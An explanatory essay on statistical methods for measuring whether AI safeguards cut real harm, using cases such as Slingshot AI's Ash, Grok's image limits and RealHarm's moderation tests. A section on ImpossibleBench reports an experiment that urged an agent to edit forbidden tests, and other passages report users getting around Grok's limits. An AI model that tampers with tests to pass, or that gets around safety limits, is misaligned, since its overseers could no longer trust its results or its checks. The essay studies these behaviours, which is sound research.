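Slingshot AI runs randomised tests on Ash, its mental health chatbot. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds, each lasting about 48 hours, that compared versions of Ash's standing instructions on real users. The outcome measured was whether users came back the next day. Only two rounds gave a clear result on their own. Combining the measured gains of the winning versions gives a 29% improvement, but those versions were chosen for their high results, which were partly luck. Correcting for this reduces the improvement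 to 13%. A developer that tests several safeguards and keeps the best one needs the same correction.

### Staggered rollout

The developer can instead introduce the check in one country at a time. The table shows overdoses per million users.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (check starts in February) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Country B (check starts in March) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
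| Country C (check starts in April) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rate falls by four in each country when the check arrives there. A news story about chatbots and medicines would probably have lowered all three rates in the same month.

This works only if the order in which countries get the safeguard is unrelated to where harm was about to change. A developer under pressure may start in a country that has just had an unusually bad month, where the rate of harm would probably have fallen anyway.

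Users can also get around a national restriction with a VPN. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, the share of Google searches about VPNs rose by 20.6 percentage points over the work week, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Italians who got around the ban make its effect look smaller than it was. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studied the ban's effect on software developers, limits this problem by using only the first week, but one week is too short to show slower effects.

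A staggered launch can also show whether a change in what a system writes affects people. One petition website tested an AI feature in some countries before launching it fully. The study's title states the result: *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025).

### Interrupted time series

If everyone gets the safeguard on the same day, researchers can only compare harm afterward with harm before. An interrupted time series does this by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing the later figures with it.

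Suppose overdoses per million users fall steadily from 14 to 9 in the six months before the check and from 8 to 3 in the six months after it. The estimated effect of the check is zero, because the rate would also have fallen from 8 to 3 if the earlier trend had continued. Someone who compared only the averages before and after would attribute the whole drop, from 11.5 to 5.5, to the check.

The method assumes the old trend would have continued without the safeguard and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. AI developers often change several things at once, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5.1 together with new cybersecurity safeguards. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a possible natural experiment, but it affected every country at once and lasted less than three weeks.

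A before-and-after comparison can mislead when the two studies measure different things, as with the limits on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early January 2026, users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of the images it sampled showed people in minimal attire. On January 9, Grok's developer, xAI, restricted image generation on X to paying users. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March in which Grok had made an image, and found that about 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent.

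The 53% and 3% figures can't show how much the limits reduced abuse, because they measure different things. The first counts anyone in minimal attire, including people who were invented or had consented. Both are also shares of Grok's output, so neither shows how many abusive images there were. Even with one consistent measure, nobody could separate the effects of two limits introduced five days apart.

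Some of the abuse may also have moved to Grok's separate app and website. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still made pictures for people without a subscription. Euronews (2026) reported that, after the second limit, AI Forensics found users could get around it through Grok's website.

### Difference-in-differences

This design compares the change in a group that got the safeguard with the change in a group that didn't. Suppose overdoses per million fall from 12 to 7 on the chatbot with the check and from 10 to 8 on a rival without it. The estimated effect is

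(7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −3.

The two chatbots can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the check. People who switch products can break this assumption. If some users leave after a block and get a wrong dose from the rival, the rival's rate might end at 9 instead of 8. The estimate becomes −4, so the check looks more effective because some of the harm moved to the rival.

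*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applies a related method to a real case. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Within a week MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such images, shut down. For three other websites, the researchers used posts in other pornographic categories to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without these two events. Deepfake activity grew on all three sites and did not fall below the estimate on any of them.

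The two events came so close together that the study treats them as one. On one site the growth began before either event, which could mean that users anticipated the law or that something else was responsible. Deepfakes may have been growing faster than other pornography anyway, because the tools were improving. Since the data cover only sites that stayed open, they don't show whether the growth there exceeded what disappeared with MrDeepfakes.

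To trace whether a safeguard has moved harm elsewhere, researchers need to follow the same people inside and outside the place where it applies, before and after it starts. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions on social media, is organised this way. An AI developer normally has data only on what people do inside its own system.

### Rare harms need enormous trials

Even a perfect randomised trial may be too small. The number of users needed in each arm is approximately

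*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If a harm befalls one user in a million and the safeguard halves it, *n* is about 47 million.

| Harm without the safeguard | Users per arm to detect a halving |
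|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million |

In every row, the expected number of people harmed in the trial is about 47 without the safeguard and 24 with it. The precision depends on the number of people harmed, so a large user base helps little if hardly any users are harmed.

Unreported harm increases the number of users needed. If the developer learns of only one overdose in ten, it needs ten times as many users, or 940 million across both arms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so even a comparison that included all of them would have been too small.

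A record without any harm is also weak evidence. If each of *n* users has a chance *p* of harm, the chance that none of them is harmed is about *e*^(−*np*), which is 5% when *np* is about 3. So if none of *n* users is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. A million users without an overdose would be consistent with a true rate of up to three per million, three times the rate in the last row of the table.

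### Is it acceptable to withhold a safeguard?

If the safeguard in the last row works as hoped, about 24 people will suffer harm that it would have prevented if there had been no trial. When the harm comes from misuse, those people may not be users, so nobody could ask for their consent.

The argument for a trial is that the developer does not yet know whether the safeguard works. It may do nothing, or it may hurt people by blocking answers they need, and without a comparison a useless safeguard could stay in place for years. This argument is good when the harm is mild and experts disagree about the benefit, but poor when the safeguard is meant to prevent help with biological weapons, because a single failure could kill a great many people and the trial would be too small for the developer to learn anything from it.

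Developers can often measure a safeguard's effect without leaving a group unprotected for comparison. If they can't launch it everywhere at once, they can randomize the order of the rollout without making anyone wait longer than necessary. They can also compare two versions of a safeguard that both seem reasonable. Before choosing a version of Ash's instructions, Slingshot AI excluded any that did worse on its safety tests.

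A developer could measure the harm done by false refusals by answering a small random share of the blocked requests that are probably harmless and tracking the outcomes. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners, describes the same general approach of intervening to reveal outcomes that a system would otherwise hide. Some practitioners could not use it because it would have broken compliance rules or cost their company too much.

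### Randomising checks inside an agent's run

Because an agent makes many decisions in a single task, a check can also be randomised at each decision instead of once per task. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for doing this. Whenever an agent proposes to use a tool, such as one that cancels an order, the software in effect tosses a coin to decide whether the proposal goes ahead as it is or first goes to a stronger model, which can change it.

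The data can answer three questions about, say, reviewing order cancellations:

- How much does one review help if later reviews remain random?
- How much does it help if there are no later reviews?
- How much better is a policy of reviewing every cancellation than never reviewing anything?

The answers differ because one review can make another unnecessary. Suppose 10% of proposed cancellations contain a mistake that would ruin the task, and any review catches it. If there are no later reviews, checking the proposal raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. If a later random review would catch the same mistake half the time, checking the proposal raises it by only 5 points.

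Answering the first question takes few assumptions, because the researchers set the probability of each review themselves. Answering the other two also takes a statistical model of how the effect varies with earlier events in the run. If that model is wrong, the estimates may be too.

The researchers tested the method in three environments. In one of them, τ-bench Retail, agents serve simulated shop customers. Reviews helped an agent running on GPT-5 nano both when it looked up information and when it changed records. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped. A developer that saw only the average might have dropped that useful check.

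The researchers also tested the method in the shop environment. They used 2,280 randomised runs to predict how much nine review policies would help, then tried each policy directly in 456 new runs. In eight of the nine cases, the measured gain fell within the predicted range.

In ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, reviews of GPT-5 nano's time calculations raised its score by 1.8 points, but this could have been due to chance. Within that group, reviews of the tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers examined 49 groups of decisions, and chance alone would produce two or three such results even if reviews did nothing. They recommend confirming promising results in a separate trial.

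The third environment, ImpossibleBench, was the only one of the three in which the outcome was a safety violation. The agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts at a programming problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, the software randomly sent either a neutral note or a message urging the agent to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The message raised the chance of a violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth. Its effect was also larger when at least 80% of the tests passed (5.7 points) than when fewer than half did (0.3 points). If deployed agents behave similarly, monitoring would be most valuable when an agent is close to finishing or running out of attempts.

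Here the researchers randomised an attack rather than a safeguard, so the result suggests where to put a check but not how well one would work. All three environments are simulations, and the agents ran on fairly small models. The method could work in a deployed system, but rare harm would still be hard to measure because a run with 20 random reviews has only one final outcome. If one run in a million ends in disaster, a developer still needs many millions of runs to detect a change in that rate.

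### When can an earlier step stand in for harm?

Researchers can run a much smaller trial if they count a more common step on the way to harm, as safety engineers do with hazards. Suppose one user in 10,000 gets a working scam script from a chatbot, and one in 100 of those goes on to defraud somebody, so the fraud rate is one in a million. A trial would need about 47 million users per arm to detect a halving of the fraud rate, but only about 470,000 to detect a halving of the rate at which users get scripts.

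The substitution works if the safeguard leaves the rest of the path unchanged. But suppose the safeguard stops only curious people, who would never have used the script. Half as many users now get one, but one in 50 of them commits fraud rather than one in 100. A trial that counted scripts would show a 50% improvement, even though the fraud rate is still one in a million.

In an experiment on Ahmia, a dark web search engine, changing the content of a warning increased help seeking, a step towards reducing harm, but there was no clear evidence that harm itself fell. Ahmia blocks searches for sexual images of children and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested nine versions of the warning over 70 days. In each ten-day cycle, the site gave each version its own day and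 chose among them at random on the tenth. Everyone who made a blocked search saw a warning, so the trial did not withhold the safeguard.

All eight persuasive messages drew more clicks on the help link than the neutral message, and those about harm to children drew the most. The overall click rate rose from 8.73% in the 70 days before the campaign to 15.67% during it. The rate of harmful searches did not clearly change.

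The comparison between messages is good evidence that wording matters. The rise from 8.73% is harder to interpret, because the new page also put the help link first, above a questionnaire, and the layout may account for part of the rise. The programme may help some people stop, but the click rate doesn't show how many, or whether children are better protected as a result.

Ash's next-day return rate is a weaker substitute. Zhu and colleagues defend it because the app records it automatically and because heavier users of Ash tend to show more improvement in symptoms of depression. But people who feel better may be more willing to keep using the app. A safer version might also lower the return rate by sending more people to a therapist, after which some would stop using Ash. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers who rely on figures that a platform already collects to explain how those figures relate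 to people's welfare.

### What incident records can show

Public databases of AI incidents record harm itself, mostly from news reports. It is tempting to read a falling count as a sign that safeguards work, but the count depends on three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported.

If use of a product triples, harm per use halves, and journalists report twice as large a share of cases, the number of reported cases triples even though the product is twice as safe. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating use and harm separately.

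They tried this on chatbot conversations about suicide in the United States. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad conversations fell from 60% to about 33%, so they concluded, with medium confidence, that chatbots had become safer per use.

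The estimated fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests of its models on difficult conversations. The researchers applied those results to every chatbot and every conversation, so their estimate can't confirm that the improvement in the tests carried over to real use. The incident databases couldn't confirm it either. In one of them, the estimated number of cases rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, mainly because two of the new entries each described large numbers of users or chatbots.

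News coverage also determines which harms appear in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that sudden and shocking events are more likely to be recorded than slow harms such as emotional dependence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. If a safeguard reduced emotional dependence in Brazil, the databases might not show it.

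Developers' threat reports draw on internal data, but the number of banned accounts depends on how hard the company looks for misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these reports also include harm the company prevented and that their criteria may change from year to year. A better detector could therefore make misuse appear to rise.

### What RealHarm can and cannot prove

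Incident records are more useful for testing whether a safeguard recognises failures that have already happened. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 with enough of the conversation to test. They wrote a safe version of each by changing the chatbot's replies, then ran both versions through ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models. The table shows six of the results.

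| System | Unsafe conversations caught (of 68) | Safe versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLMGuard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to moderate | 61 | 5 |

The first three, which are commercial moderation tools, caught between 10% and 50% of the unsafe conversations. Lakera and LLMGuard caught more but flagged about half of the safe versions. The paper's false-positive rates look lower because they are the share of each system's flags that were wrong, not the share of safe conversations it flagged.

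These results show that the tools, as tested, would have missed many known failures. One reason is that more than a third of the incidents involved false information, which a filter for abusive language isn't designed to detect. GPT-4o had an advantage because its instructions listed the dataset's own categories of harm and because it had written the first drafts of the safe versions.

The results don't show what share of harmful conversations the tools stop in use, because an incident enters the collection only after every safeguard in place has failed. Suppose a filter stops 990 of 1,000 harmful answers and the other ten make the news. The filter would catch none of those ten in a test, even though it stops 99% of harmful answers.

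They also don't show how much harm better tools would prevent, because a flag helps only if the system acts on it. RealHarm also counts harm to the company that runs the chatbot, which in almost 90% of cases was damage to its reputation. Le Jeune and colleagues themselves warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

### Who holds the data?

The developer knows when each safeguard changed, which users it applied to and which requests it blocked, but other organizations hold the records of harm, such as hospitals for overdoses and banks for fraud. To measure a safeguard's effect on harm, someone would have to link the developer's records to theirs, with strong privacy protections.

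Outsiders usually lack the data and access needed to trace a change in harm to a safeguard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to find an incident's cause. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) notes that independent researchers have no established way to measure how well chatbot moderation works, and that companies rarely give them access for automated testing.

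The law requires some reporting, mostly to governments. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines run from two to 15 days, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. The Act also requires many of these companies to monitor their products after release, but doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

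California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers fewer companies and fewer harms. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The state will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the incidents that count, including injuries caused by a model that escapes control and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A fatal overdose after a chatbot's wrong answer would probably not qualify. New York will have a similarly narrow law from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

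None of these reports would let an outsider estimate a safeguard's effect. An estimate would require the date and place of each change, the number of users it covered, and counts of both harmful and harmless cases, made the same way before and after the change.

Researchers can sometimes collect part of this data themselves. Because Grok answers in public on X, Fontana and colleagues were able to gather 2 million of its conversations in five weeks, using ten of their own accounts. They could not retrieve the images for 1,436 of the conversations they wanted to examine, possibly because X or the users had deleted them, so some of the worst cases may be missing. Most people talk to chatbots in private, so outsiders can't collect even an incomplete sample of those conversations this way.
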